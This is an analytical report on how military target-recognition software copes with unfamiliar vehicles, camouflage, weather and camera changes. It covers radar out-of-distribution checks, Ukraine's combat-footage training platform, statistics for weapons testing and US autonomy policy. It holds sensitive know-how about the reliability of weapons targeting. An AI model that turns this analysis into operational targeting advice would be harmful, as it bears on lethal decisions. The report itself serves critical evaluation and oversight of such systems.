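Inkawhich tested this range of cases on radar images. He repeatedly chose seven of the ten MSTAR vehicles at random as the known classes and trained a small classifier on 25 image chips of each. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 250 runs.

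| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on three backgrounds | 52.5% to 68.3% | 87.2% to 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

After ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about noise than about the vehicles it knew. Showing it images of ships during training almost completely fixed this, but barely helped with vehicles held out of training, the case that matters most in war. Even the good scores on simulated vehicles may partly reflect how simulated images look, since the images of known vehicles were all real.

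Averages over random choices also hide how much the results depend on which vehicles are unknown. Lee and Kim's softmax check got much worse when they swapped the known and unknown halves of MSTAR, and their check using the Mahalanobis distance got worse by even more. They set each class's limit at the largest distance among its training images, which requires no unknown vehicles. Group A is the half with the howitzer and the BMP-2, and group B is the half with the two tanks.

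| Known group | Training images used | AUROC | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 93% | 99% | 9% |
| A | 25% | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| A | 10% | 85% | 2% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 45% | 86% | 9% |

With group B known, the check was slightly worse than a coin toss. In the rows for group A, the ranking stays fairly good, but the threshold goes from accepting nearly everything with a large training set to rejecting nearly everything with a small one. This is probably because a large set contains a few odd images that loosen the threshold, while a small one is so easy for the network to fit that its features cluster more tightly than those of any new image.

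Lee and Kim propose comparing how a new image's features differ from those of stored images from each class. At the same 25%, this raised AUROC from 45% to 63% for group B but lowered it from 91% to 87% for group A.

A recogniser that classifies known targets more accurately may also be better at spotting unfamiliar ones. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained several methods on seven MSTAR vehicle types and found that the methods more accurate on those types tended to reject the three types left out of training more reliably. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, consider existing checks poorly suited to satellite and aerial images in general, because data are scarce, scenes mix objects of many sizes, and conditions vary widely.

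### Is the check reading the ground?

In MSTAR, a held-out vehicle may sit on ground that doesn't appear in the training images. Shaya's networks identified three-quarters of the chips from the background alone, so an ordinary network's features may well contain information about the ground. A check that uses those features could therefore flag a new vehicle because the grass around it is new. None of these radar studies tested for this effect, which would make every held-out result above look better than it should.

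In the field, the same habit would cause errors in both directions. A known T-72 parked in a factory yard would look unfamiliar, and a new tank on a familiar range would look familiar. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term "spurious" for inputs like the second, with the usual surroundings but not the usual object. Such inputs may be common, since Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that unfamiliar photographs generally share background regions with familiar ones. They therefore use pieces of background from the training images as stand-ins for unknown objects and train the network to respond weakly to them.

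A simple test for radar would be to blank out the vehicle in every chip, train the network and the check on what remains, and measure AUROC for the held-out types again. If AUROC stays well above 50%, the check can detect a new vehicle type from the ground alone. Swapping the clutter around the vehicles, as Peng and colleagues did for recognisers, would then show whether a check given whole chips relies on that clutter.

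### A new tank or an old one under dust

Flagging new types of vehicle makes it harder to recognise known ones that are dusty, armoured or seen from a new angle. Both kinds of vehicle differ from the training data, so neither a single familiarity score nor a confidence threshold can tell them apart.

Inkawhich measured this conflict. He trained a classifier on radar images taken at 17° and compared the scores of known vehicles at 30° with those of held-out vehicles. The scores largely overlapped, so a threshold strict enough to catch the held-out vehicles would also have flagged most of the known ones at 30°. Yet in a test with four vehicle types, his classifier still named about 81% of vehicles correctly at that angle.

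Rainey and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, got similar results with a nearest-neighbour check. They trained networks on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles, with heavy random noise added, and set the check's threshold to flag 1% of such images. The table gives the range across the four networks they examined closely.

| Test images | Flagged | Labelled correctly |
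|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured images at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured images at about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The simulated images without noise were easy to label, but the check flagged many of them, probably because they were cleaner than anything in training. For one network, the check flagged 109 of the 114 images at 30°, yet the network labelled about 80% of those 109 correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a network can still label images correctly. Their 30° set is small and covers only two vehicle types, but the result for the simulated images without noise is based on 1,345 images and supports the same conclusion.

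Better training can ease the conflict. Some of the methods that Hofmeijer and colleagues review train a network to use features that stay the same when the weather or scene changes. A dusty T-72 would then have features close to those of a clean one, and a check would accept it. Fittings are harder to handle, because a network that has learned to ignore cages, logs and metal shells has also learned to ignore much of what might reveal a new tank.

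Most tests of these checks miss this problem because they use only clean images of the known classes. The "full-spectrum" test in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes the usual images of unknown classes, but also damaged and restyled images of known classes, which the check should accept. A military version would count T-72s covered in netting or mud as known and a new type of tank as unknown, and score the check on both together.

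Software could also measure image quality separately, using the contrast between a boxed vehicle and its surroundings or the sharpness of the vehicle's edges. It could then withhold the label when quality is below the level at which recognition failed in trials. This would separate images too poor to identify from clear images unlike anything known, so a person could move closer in the first case and call an analyst in the second. A familiarity check may not detect poor image quality. Lehmann and colleagues suspected that cloud barely changes the features of some satellite-image networks, in which case the distance between those features would barely change either. Like a separate quality measure, Shaya's angle-gap rule uses something other than the image's features.

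### Objects that never get a box

Most systems in the field have to find objects before they name them, so a check that examines only the boxes a detector draws around objects will miss any object the detector didn't box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard test for such checks, which runs a trained object detector on images of things it was never taught. A detector trained on street scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one collection. Published scores for checks on that collection therefore covered only about 40% of the images, and readers couldn't tell from the scores that the rest were left out.

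The detector may also draw a box around the wrong thing. In an image of camels shown by Montoya and colleagues, it boxes something else and labels it a car. A check that rejects the "car" gets full credit, even though the system has missed the camels.

A rebuilt version of the test included marked unknown objects, sorted by their similarity to the known classes. Detectors found the similar objects more often, but also more often labeled them as a known class. They tended to miss the dissimilar ones. A detector would therefore probably find a new tank but mislabel it, and it might miss a low, unmanned ground vehicle that looks like nothing in the training set.

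The check can flag only vehicles the detector has boxed, so its misses add to the detector's. If a detector boxes 60 of 100 unknown vehicles and the check flags 90% of those boxes, the operator gets 54 warnings, even though the check's own score is 90%.

A separate check can learn the background instead of the targets. *GEPC* (2026) treats radar patches of open sea as familiar and any patch with a ship in it as unfamiliar, so no one has to list the types of ship. This approach suits the sea because most of the sea looks alike. On land, it would also have to handle sheds, boulders and parked cars.

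### What theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, ask when a check can be learned at all. They describe the images that a system meets as a mixture:

P_use(x) = (1 − π) × P_known(x) + π × P_unknown(x)

The training examples come only from P_known, so the share π and P_unknown are hidden. Detection is learnable if a single training method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for any unknown images within an agreed range.

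Fang and colleagues prove that if known and unknown images can overlap, no method can in general learn the best possible check for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a tank four kilometres away is six pixels high in the image, and a T-72 and a new tank produce the same blur. The best answer depends on which tank produces that blur more often. The training images contain only T-72s, so they would be the same whether the war had many new tanks or none, and more such images would not help.

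Removing the overlap isn't always enough. They show that, for the simplest kind of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also prove positive results for far cases, where unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. They advise against expecting one check to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this theory is too pessimistic, since the checks work reasonably well in practice. Several of the impossible problems become learnable if the number of training images required can vary from case to case, rather than one fixed number having to be enough for every case. This helps in theory, but a developer preparing for an unknown enemy vehicle doesn't know which case applies, so they can't tell how many images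 are enough.

**Conformal prediction** gives each image a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The developer takes labelled images that were not used in training and records, for each, one minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the true class. With 99 images, the 90th smallest of these numbers becomes the limit q. The set for a new image contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, an image with 55% for "T-72", 35% for "T-62" and 10% for "truck" gets the set "T-72 or T-62".

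The guarantee holds for any recogniser, though a bad one produces larger sets. But it assumes that the new images and the 99 are interchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together. That assumption fails if the 99 come from a summer range and the new images from a winter front. The set also can't contain the right label for a new type of tank, because that label is not on the list. And 90% is an average over all images, so a rare vehicle could get the right label in its set much less often.

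The same idea can set the threshold of a familiarity check, and the nearest-neighbour rule above comes close to doing this. A threshold set this way limits how often the check flags familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it misses.

### The case for a partial warning

A check that can't be perfect may still be worth running. In the example with 1,000 detections, having a person review the 78 flagged ones would cut the share of unfamiliar objects among the accepted labels from 5% to about 2%.

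On the measured radar images in Rainey and colleagues' study, the check flagged 32% of the images for the most accurate network, and those contained 56% of its mistakes. That network's accuracy was 92% on the accepted images and 78% on the flagged ones. The least accurate network's accuracy was 76% on accepted images and 52% on flagged ones. Sending flagged images to an analyst would therefore catch mistakes considerably faster than picking images at random, though the analyst would have to look at almost a third of them. A seeker in the last seconds of flight has no analyst, so it would either ignore the flag or give up many targets it had identified correctly.

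The rate of flags can also be useful, even if most individual flags are wrong. If a check normally flags 50 of every 1,000 detections, chance alone would rarely take that above 70, provided the detections come from separate objects and not from successive frames of the same one. A day with 150 flags per 1,000 detections means that something has changed, such as the weather, the camera or the enemy's vehicles. The unit can then have people check a sample of that day's labels before relying on the rest.

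## How far do combat footage and larger pre-trained models close the gap?

A sudden rise in flagged images can show a unit that conditions have changed, but the recogniser does not improve until someone trains it on images of those conditions. Ukraine probably has more recent combat footage than any other country, and in 2026 it began letting outside companies train models on that footage.

### What Ukraine has collected

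Ukraine's Defence Ministry set up the Avengers Labs platform to let companies train recognisers on battlefield images. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from the Delta battlefield system. A detection system trained on these frames now analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

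The number of separate flights is a better measure of variety than hours of video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and add little to training. At 25 frames per second, 5 million frames would make only 56 hours of continuous video, but UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes what seems to be the same collection as coming from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would supply about 100 frames on average.

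A separate collection is much longer, at half a million hours. The American company Enabled Intelligence announced it in June 2026 for users in NATO and Ukraine (Zavadska, 2026, *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset*). RBC-Ukraine reports that the footage has preliminary labels, but neither report gives the number of labelled frames or the share of the video that shows any target, which makes the collection harder to judge.

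Britain became the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs under an agreement signed on 24 August 2026. Ukraine had already announced in April that it would share battlefield data with German partners (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British firms can now train on the platform, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

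The firms work inside a secure system and cannot download the images, which the ministry anonymises and releases after a delay to protect soldiers (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Because of this delay, whose length is not public, the firms get pictures of the newest vehicle modifications late.

### What "70% of enemy targets" leaves out

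The ministry says its system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This figure is recall, the share of true targets found, and the ministry does not describe how it measured this.

It also gives no false alarm rate. The system analyses about 3,300 streams a day. Suppose they contain 1,000 targets and the system finds 700. If it raised one false alarm per ten streams, 68% of its alarms would be right, but at one per stream that would fall to 18%, even though it would still detect 70% of targets. CSIS does report a 1.6% false positive rate for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, so such figures are not always secret.

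The meaning of 70% also depends on what counts as one detection. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of finding a tank in any single frame, independently of the other frames. Over 24 frames, about a second of video, it has a 71% chance of finding the tank at least once. Real frames are too similar to be independent, so the true gain would be smaller. Even so, the same detector could score far higher if it is scored on the share of tanks it finds at least once rather than the share of frames in which it finds them.

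Calculating the 70% also required knowing how many targets were there. The obvious method is to have analysts label a sample of video, but they miss targets too, and are most likely to miss the best-hidden vehicles. If analysts find 800 of 1,000 targets and the software finds 560 of those 800, its recall appears to be 70%. But if it finds only 20 of the 200 they missed, it has found 580 of the 1,000, and its true recall is 58%.

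An average can also hide failures in particular conditions. A system that finds 80% of targets in clear weather and 30% in snow averages 70% if a fifth of the targets are in snow. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but gives no figures for these conditions.

The 70% figure has been defined in different ways. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* gave it for "vehicles and equipment", while the later statement gives it for "all enemy targets", which would include infantry. Digital State describes it as the figure for recognising and classifying equipment, which is harder than detecting it. The system may have improved just enough to offset a harder test, or the ministry may have reused an old result.

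*12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, an earlier count from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, does not explain whether a tank filmed by three drones counts once or three times.

The 70% figure may still be accurate, and software that found that many targets with few false alarms would be very useful to analysts who cannot watch every stream. But the figure can't be compared with those for Maven, and it doesn't show how much of the gap the combat footage closed. Measuring that would require a score for the same detector trained without the footage.

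### From roadside cameras to drones

The Avengers team switched from roadside cameras to drone video in its first year, when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine. This was a large distribution shift, and the roadside images contained little that could prepare a model for it. Tanks can appear much smaller in drone video. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, a seven-metre tank seen from the side covers about 390 pixels at 30 metres, but only about 12 at one kilometre. Drone video also shows more of the roof and less of the wheels, and the tank may be under trees instead of on a road.

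CSIS gives no accuracy figures for the roadside models, before or after the change. Its account also suggests that part of the problem was a lack of targets. Russian vehicles had stopped driving past the cameras, so even a perfect recogniser would have found little there. The case is good evidence that the training data no longer matched the job well, but it doesn't show how badly the old models performed on drone video.

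The team responded with largely organisational measures. It wrote labelling rules that covered resolution, season and other details, so that volunteers and companies would label images consistently. Developers can use those details to select footage, so a drone manufacturer, for example, can ask for images from a particular altitude and type of camera.

### Small models for particular cameras

Avengers and outside developers then trained many small models, each for one kind of data, such as satellite images or footage from a particular drone. CSIS reports that these were much more accurate on drone footage than a single model for all kinds of data, though it gives no scores.

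A likely reason is that a model for one camera has less variation to learn. If a drone always flies at about 300 metres with the same lens, its model doesn't need to recognise tanks that fill the frame. Small models also run on the cheap chips that fit in a drone, and developers can retrain them quickly.

But a specialised model depends more on conditions staying the same. A new camera or a higher flight path can produce images unlike those it was trained on, whereas a broader model might have seen similar ones. An army with ten specialised models also has to update each one. If each needs 300 images of a new kind of cage from its own camera, that makes 3,000 in total, and some cameras may not have filmed the cage at all.

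### Can retraining keep up?

To update a recogniser, developers collect images of whatever has changed, label them, train the model, test it and deploy it to the drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025), the dataset gains thousands of videos a day, and a dedicated team labels them continuously. CSIS says developers retrain recognisers frequently, but neither source reports how long it takes to produce a working update after a new vehicle modification appears.

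The closest published figure is for recognising drones by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of it for training, and then updates its listening stations remotely. Changing hardware takes longer, and fitting ZIR, a target-recognition kit, to a new type of drone takes between several weeks and a month. C-UAS Hub reports that drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks. Those changes can alter both the targets in the air and the cameras that a recogniser depends on.

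The following timeline uses invented times for a new kind of cage that crews replace after six weeks:

| Step | Quick update | Slow update |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 300 images | Days 1–7 | Days 1–30 |
| Label them | Days 8–9 | Days 31–40 |
| Train the model | Day 10 | Days 41–42 |
| Test it | Days 11–13 | Days 43–50 |
| Deploy it to the drones | Day 14 | Days 51–70 |
| Crews switch to another cage | Day 42 | Day 42 |

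The quick update is in use for the last four of the cage's six weeks, while the slow one arrives four weeks after crews have switched to another design. The slow update may still help if the new cage looks similar or some vehicles still carry the old one, so developers should normally keep older images in the training set.

Training takes the least time in both cases. Collection time differs most, from a week at 43 usable images a day to a month at 10. A model can therefore take a long time to learn a rare modification, however fast the computers are. Simulated images could shorten collection.

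Collection can also miss the images that the software fails on. CSIS explains that algorithms help prioritize live streams by how much activity they show, so drones over fairly empty fields get low priority. If a new kind of shell covering tanks stops the software from detecting them, a field full of tanks can look empty. Fewer people then watch that stream, and images of the new shell are less likely to reach the training set. Having people check a random sample of low-priority streams would help.

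### What larger pre-trained models add

Foundation models could reduce the need for this retraining. They learn from enormous image collections that include snow, dust and aerial views, so fewer conditions in war should be completely new to them. However, military vehicles are rare in those collections.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well public models perform without military training. The group, from TNO and partners in five other European countries, ran eight families of detectors, pre-trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The frames are not public, so no public model could have trained on them. They show people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles such as the T-72, the BMP-1 and several howitzers.

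The detectors had to find people and vehicles, but not identify the type of vehicle. Even so, the best, RT-DETR, reached an average precision of only about 30 out of 100. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

The models had other difficulties besides unfamiliar vehicles. Most had no "tank" category, so a box around a tank counted only if the model labeled it a truck, a bus or some other vehicle. The models also worked with images of 640 by 640 pixels, so a vehicle 30 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide would shrink to 10 pixels.

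Liezenga and colleagues then trained each detector further on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. This improved detection from the air but made it worse from the ground. About 80% of the test frames were taken from the ground, so the overall scores fell. Someone choosing a detector for a drone by its overall score would therefore have picked the version that performed worse from the air.

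The improvement with aerial footage shows that images of other vehicles in another country can help. Either the viewpoint or the place could explain the improvement, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, some of it in snow. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The low scores make that likely, but they did not train on their military footage, so the study does not show how much this would help.

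Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* that vision-language models can recognise objects in varied conditions without task-specific training, but struggle to locate them in the image. They propose using a separate detector to locate objects and the vision-language model to identify them. This could help identify a new type of vehicle, provided the detector finds it.

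Results on public combat footage may overstate this ability. Alblas and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have been trained on images from their three Ukrainian videos. They also gave the model images already cropped around the vehicles. Newer general-purpose models are much stronger, but in the tests on civilian drone photographs, GPT-6-Astra was still less accurate on those taken from greater heights.

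Shaya's early tests on MSTAR suggest that radar benefits less from web images. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) describes a common test of this that leaves the large model unchanged and adds only a very simple classifier, so the score depends mostly on whether the model's existing features distinguish the targets. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has taken DINOv2, a model built on web images, and trained versions of it further on radar images.

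Zhou and colleagues report that models trained specifically on radar do well at detection but still generalise poorly in classification, because their training sets are too small and too uniform. One such model, SARATR-X, scored low in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, which is consistent with this finding.

Large models may help most before deployment. Avengers already uses AI models to help analysts label video. A large model on a server could suggest boxes and names for objects, and people could correct them before the images are used to train a small model for a drone. That would speed up labelling, but it would not supply pictures of a cage that nobody has filmed. If people accept the suggestions too readily, the large model's mistakes could also pass to every small model trained on those labels.

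### Would data from Ukraine work elsewhere?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a recogniser trained on Ukrainian combat images and then used in another country. The available evidence suggests that how much combat footage and larger pre-trained models help depends on what changes between training and use.

Recognisers can lose accuracy when the terrain changes. Maven's accuracy fell when it moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, and that of Shaya's radar networks collapsed in new scenes with the same vehicles. But both were trained on a narrow range of backgrounds. Ukraine's footage covers several years, all seasons, and fields, forests and towns. A recogniser trained on it would probably work better in the Baltic countries, where much of the landscape is similar, than in a desert or on a tropical coast.

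NATO armies preparing for a war with Russia need images of the vehicles that Ukraine films every day. The images should also help recognise the Soviet-designed tanks that many other armies use, though their paint and fittings may differ. They would be of little direct use for identifying Chinese warships. The ministry's list covers targets but doesn't mention labels for friendly vehicles. Ukraine uses Western tanks such as the Leopard 2, so its drones have probably filmed some, but a NATO user would need enough labelled examples to keep a recogniser from mistaking them for Russian ones.

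The images come from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. They should be most useful for similar cameras at similar heights, and they cannot replace measured radar images. Even a change of camera seems to matter, since Ukrainian developers found that separate models for particular drones worked better than one model for all of them.

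The first British projects will not show how far combat footage and larger pre-trained models close the gap. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding bases, and the other develops low-power AI chips. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* sets out plans for joint work on checking AI systems and research on synthetic data, but it is not legally binding and does not mention a test in another theatre.

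The footage from France and Norway would suit such a test, because it includes T-72s and BMP-1s in places where neither army in Ukraine has fought. Researchers could train one detector on Avengers images and another on civilian drone images, then compare them on that footage. They could also add a few hundred local images to each training set. Ukrainian data might be valuable even if the first detector did poorly without local images, because it might need far fewer of them than the second to reach the same accuracy.

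## What can testing before deployment show?

A test on the French and Norwegian footage would measure accuracy for those places, cameras and seasons. To predict accuracy on another front from that score, a commander would need to know how accuracy changes with each condition and how common each condition is there.

### What a test score estimates

A test score is an average over the conditions in the test. If a(c) is the recogniser's accuracy in condition c, and w(c) is the share of test images from that condition, the expected score is

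score = Σ w(c) × a(c)

Suppose a recogniser labels 92% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 45% in snow. It scores about 87% on a test where 10% of images show snow. On a winter front where 70% of images show snow, it scores about 59%. If the testers had published separate figures for clear weather and snow, a commander could have worked out the 59% in advance.

In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, Kuntz (2025) argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to make such predictions. She writes that some programmes have excellent measures of their own, but she sees no sign of department-wide measures that could inform decisions in a command centre.

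### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a recogniser has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. The result therefore supports a failure rate of at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

A few failures raise the number of trials needed to support the same 1% limit:

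| Failures | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Lower error rates take far more testing to confirm. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 flights in the 2003 Iraq war. To support a rate of at most one false engagement in that many flights, testers would need about 123,000 flights with no false engagements.

These figures assume that trials are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. If 300 frames come from ten passes over a tank, and all 30 frames in a pass succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent trials. Ten successes support a failure rate of at most 26%. Likewise, 300 separate flights over the same three T-72s reveal little about a fourth with different fittings.

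### Near-duplicates in the training and test sets

Near-duplicates do more damage when some are in the training set and others are in the test set. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of a video's frames to training and 20% to testing. The frames immediately before and after a test frame will both be in the test set only 4% of the time (20% × 20%). In the other 96% of cases, the recogniser has trained on an almost identical picture.

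Developers can avoid this by assigning each whole flight to either the training set or the test set. The same vehicle or field still appears in both sets if the drone returned the next day, so a stricter test also separates vehicles, places and dates.

Splitting test data by date can show how quickly a recogniser loses accuracy. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, recommend testing on separate segments of a dataset to estimate a system's rate of decay and likely shelf life. They studied malware and network intrusions, but the method would suit drone video. A developer could train on footage up to March and test on each later month. If accuracy were 90% in April, 84% in May and 78% in June, an army that required 80% would have to retrain after about two months.

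Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how one measurement is distributed in two sets of data. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of vehicles in the training images but only 30% in the new ones are under 40 pixels long, the statistic is at least 0.4. The test needs no labels, so a unit could run it in the field. However, it detects a change in the images, which may or may not reduce accuracy.

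### 3,600 combinations

Ten vehicles, six configurations, five kinds of weather, four angles and three ranges make 3,600 combinations. To support a 1% limit on the failure rate for every combination, testers would need 299 straight successes in each. That is more than a million trials, which would take 59 years at 50 trials a day.

Testers can instead pick combinations at random. If the recogniser has no failures in 300 random picks, its overall failure rate is probably at most 1%. But 1% of 3,600 combinations is 36, and the recogniser could fail on those every time. They might be a T-72 with a cage in fog, snow or dust, at every angle and range. A random test of 300 would miss all 36 about one time in twenty. Random picks also have to reflect how often each combination occurs in the field, or the measured failure rate won't apply there.

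**Pairwise testing** covers every pair of settings, such as snow with a steep angle, at least once. It takes at least 60 tests, because vehicles and configurations alone make 60 pairs. But in a 60-test design, the T-72 with a cage appears only once, so it is tested in only one kind of weather. If the recogniser fails on it only in snow, there is about a four-in-five chance that the tests will miss the problem. Covering every set of three settings takes at least 300 tests. Even then, one success in a combination is weak evidence, because a recogniser that fails there half the time still has an even chance of passing a single test.

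Statistical models can pool results from different tests. A simple model estimates a separate effect on accuracy for each vehicle, configuration, kind of weather, angle and range, then adds the effects together. It has only 24 numbers to estimate, and every test in snow helps to predict the results of other tests in snow. Its predictions are wrong when one setting changes the effect of another. Suppose accuracy is 95% for a bare tank in clear weather, and adding either a cage or snow lowers it by 10 points. The model predicts 75% for both together. If the recogniser had been relying on gaps in the cage, and snow fills them, the true figure could be 30%.

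With Shaya's partial radar library, the recognizer did far worse at 60° on vehicle types that had no training images at that angle than on the rest. Testers who had averaged over vehicles and angles separately would have missed this interaction between vehicle type and angle.

Testers can look for such interactions by using simulation to pick combinations that seem likely to fail, then concentrating their tests on those. A test weighted towards hard cases finds more faults, but its raw average does not estimate performance in the field. None of these designs covers a condition missing from the list, as turtle tanks probably would have been before April 2024.

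### What the rules require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether a new text has since replaced the January 2023 version. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that compressed testing.

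Several requirements in the 2023 version bear directly on distribution shift. The right-hand column gives examples of how testers could apply them to a recogniser.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts | Vehicles with nets, cages and new paint |
| Evidence that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data | A timed update for a new kind of cage |
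| Appropriate testing of later changes, to check that critical safety features still work | A fresh test of each retrained model |
| Monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests | A watch for new cameras, seasons and terrain |
| A new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or environment differ substantially | A move from Europe to the Pacific |

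The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" without specifying an accuracy, a number of trials or a statistical confidence level. This allows the standard to be matched to the weapon, but two programmes could comply after very different amounts of testing. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section that requires realistic testing and retesting.

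Frequent retraining makes retesting harder. In the quick update for a new cage, developers had 300 images and three days for testing. They could rerun thousands of stored images overnight to check that the recogniser still worked on older vehicles. But if they held back 60 of the new images for testing and the recogniser got them all right, its failure rate on the new cage could still be as high as about 5%. Holding back more images would leave fewer for training.

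The directive covers weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not extend to systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets to a commander. Maven's recognisers can therefore influence a strike without going through the directive's tests. CSIS wants the update to treat software as a weapon system when it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That change would still leave out software that only makes recommendations.

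### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Several of the directive's requirements depend on the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

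The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts. Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, members of the congressional armed services committees wrote in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). Even with the shorter list, the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The members added that by 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, which makes test results harder for outsiders to check.

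*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This is the staff's judgement of the risk, not a count of faulty weapons. The armed services also run their own tests, so less oversight does not necessarily mean fewer tests.

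A separate audit from October 2026 found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included target recognition and a counter-camouflage weapon, but their inclusion does not mean they broke the guidelines.

The current version of the British Ministry of Defence's AI rules, JSP 936, dates from November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. NATO's principles also call for testing throughout a system's life but, like the American directive, don't set a pass mark.

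### Is it enough to beat a tired analyst?

With no set pass mark, one sensible standard in principle is that a recogniser need only beat the people who would otherwise do the job, who may be tired and short of time. Even a recogniser that scores 50% in thick haze could be useful if analysts score 40% on the same images. Testing analysts also helps to show whether a recogniser fails because the images lack detail or because they differ from its training data. If analysts can still name the vehicle, the image contains enough detail.

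The comparison has to use the same images, time limit and mix of conditions. The public figures for Maven fall short of this, because they give soldiers' accuracy on tanks overall but not in snow. An average can even pick the wrong winner. Suppose analysts score 85% in clear weather and 70% in snow, against the recogniser's 92% and 45%:

| | Test with 10% snow | Front with 70% snow |
|---|---|---|
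| Analysts | 83.5% | 74.5% |
| Recogniser | 87.3% | 59.1% |

Critics such as Missy Cummings, who blamed narrow training data for the Air Force recogniser's failure, argue that average scores are a poor guide because the software's perception is brittle. The table supports that objection to a single average, but an army could still compare people and software in each condition, then use the recogniser in clear weather and analysts in snow. Conditions that nobody tested are a harder problem. People may cope better in them because they can reason that a tank under a shed is still a tank. But few of the public experiments on weather, angle or camouflage had people label the same images, so there is little measurement of how much more brittle recognisers are than trained analysts.

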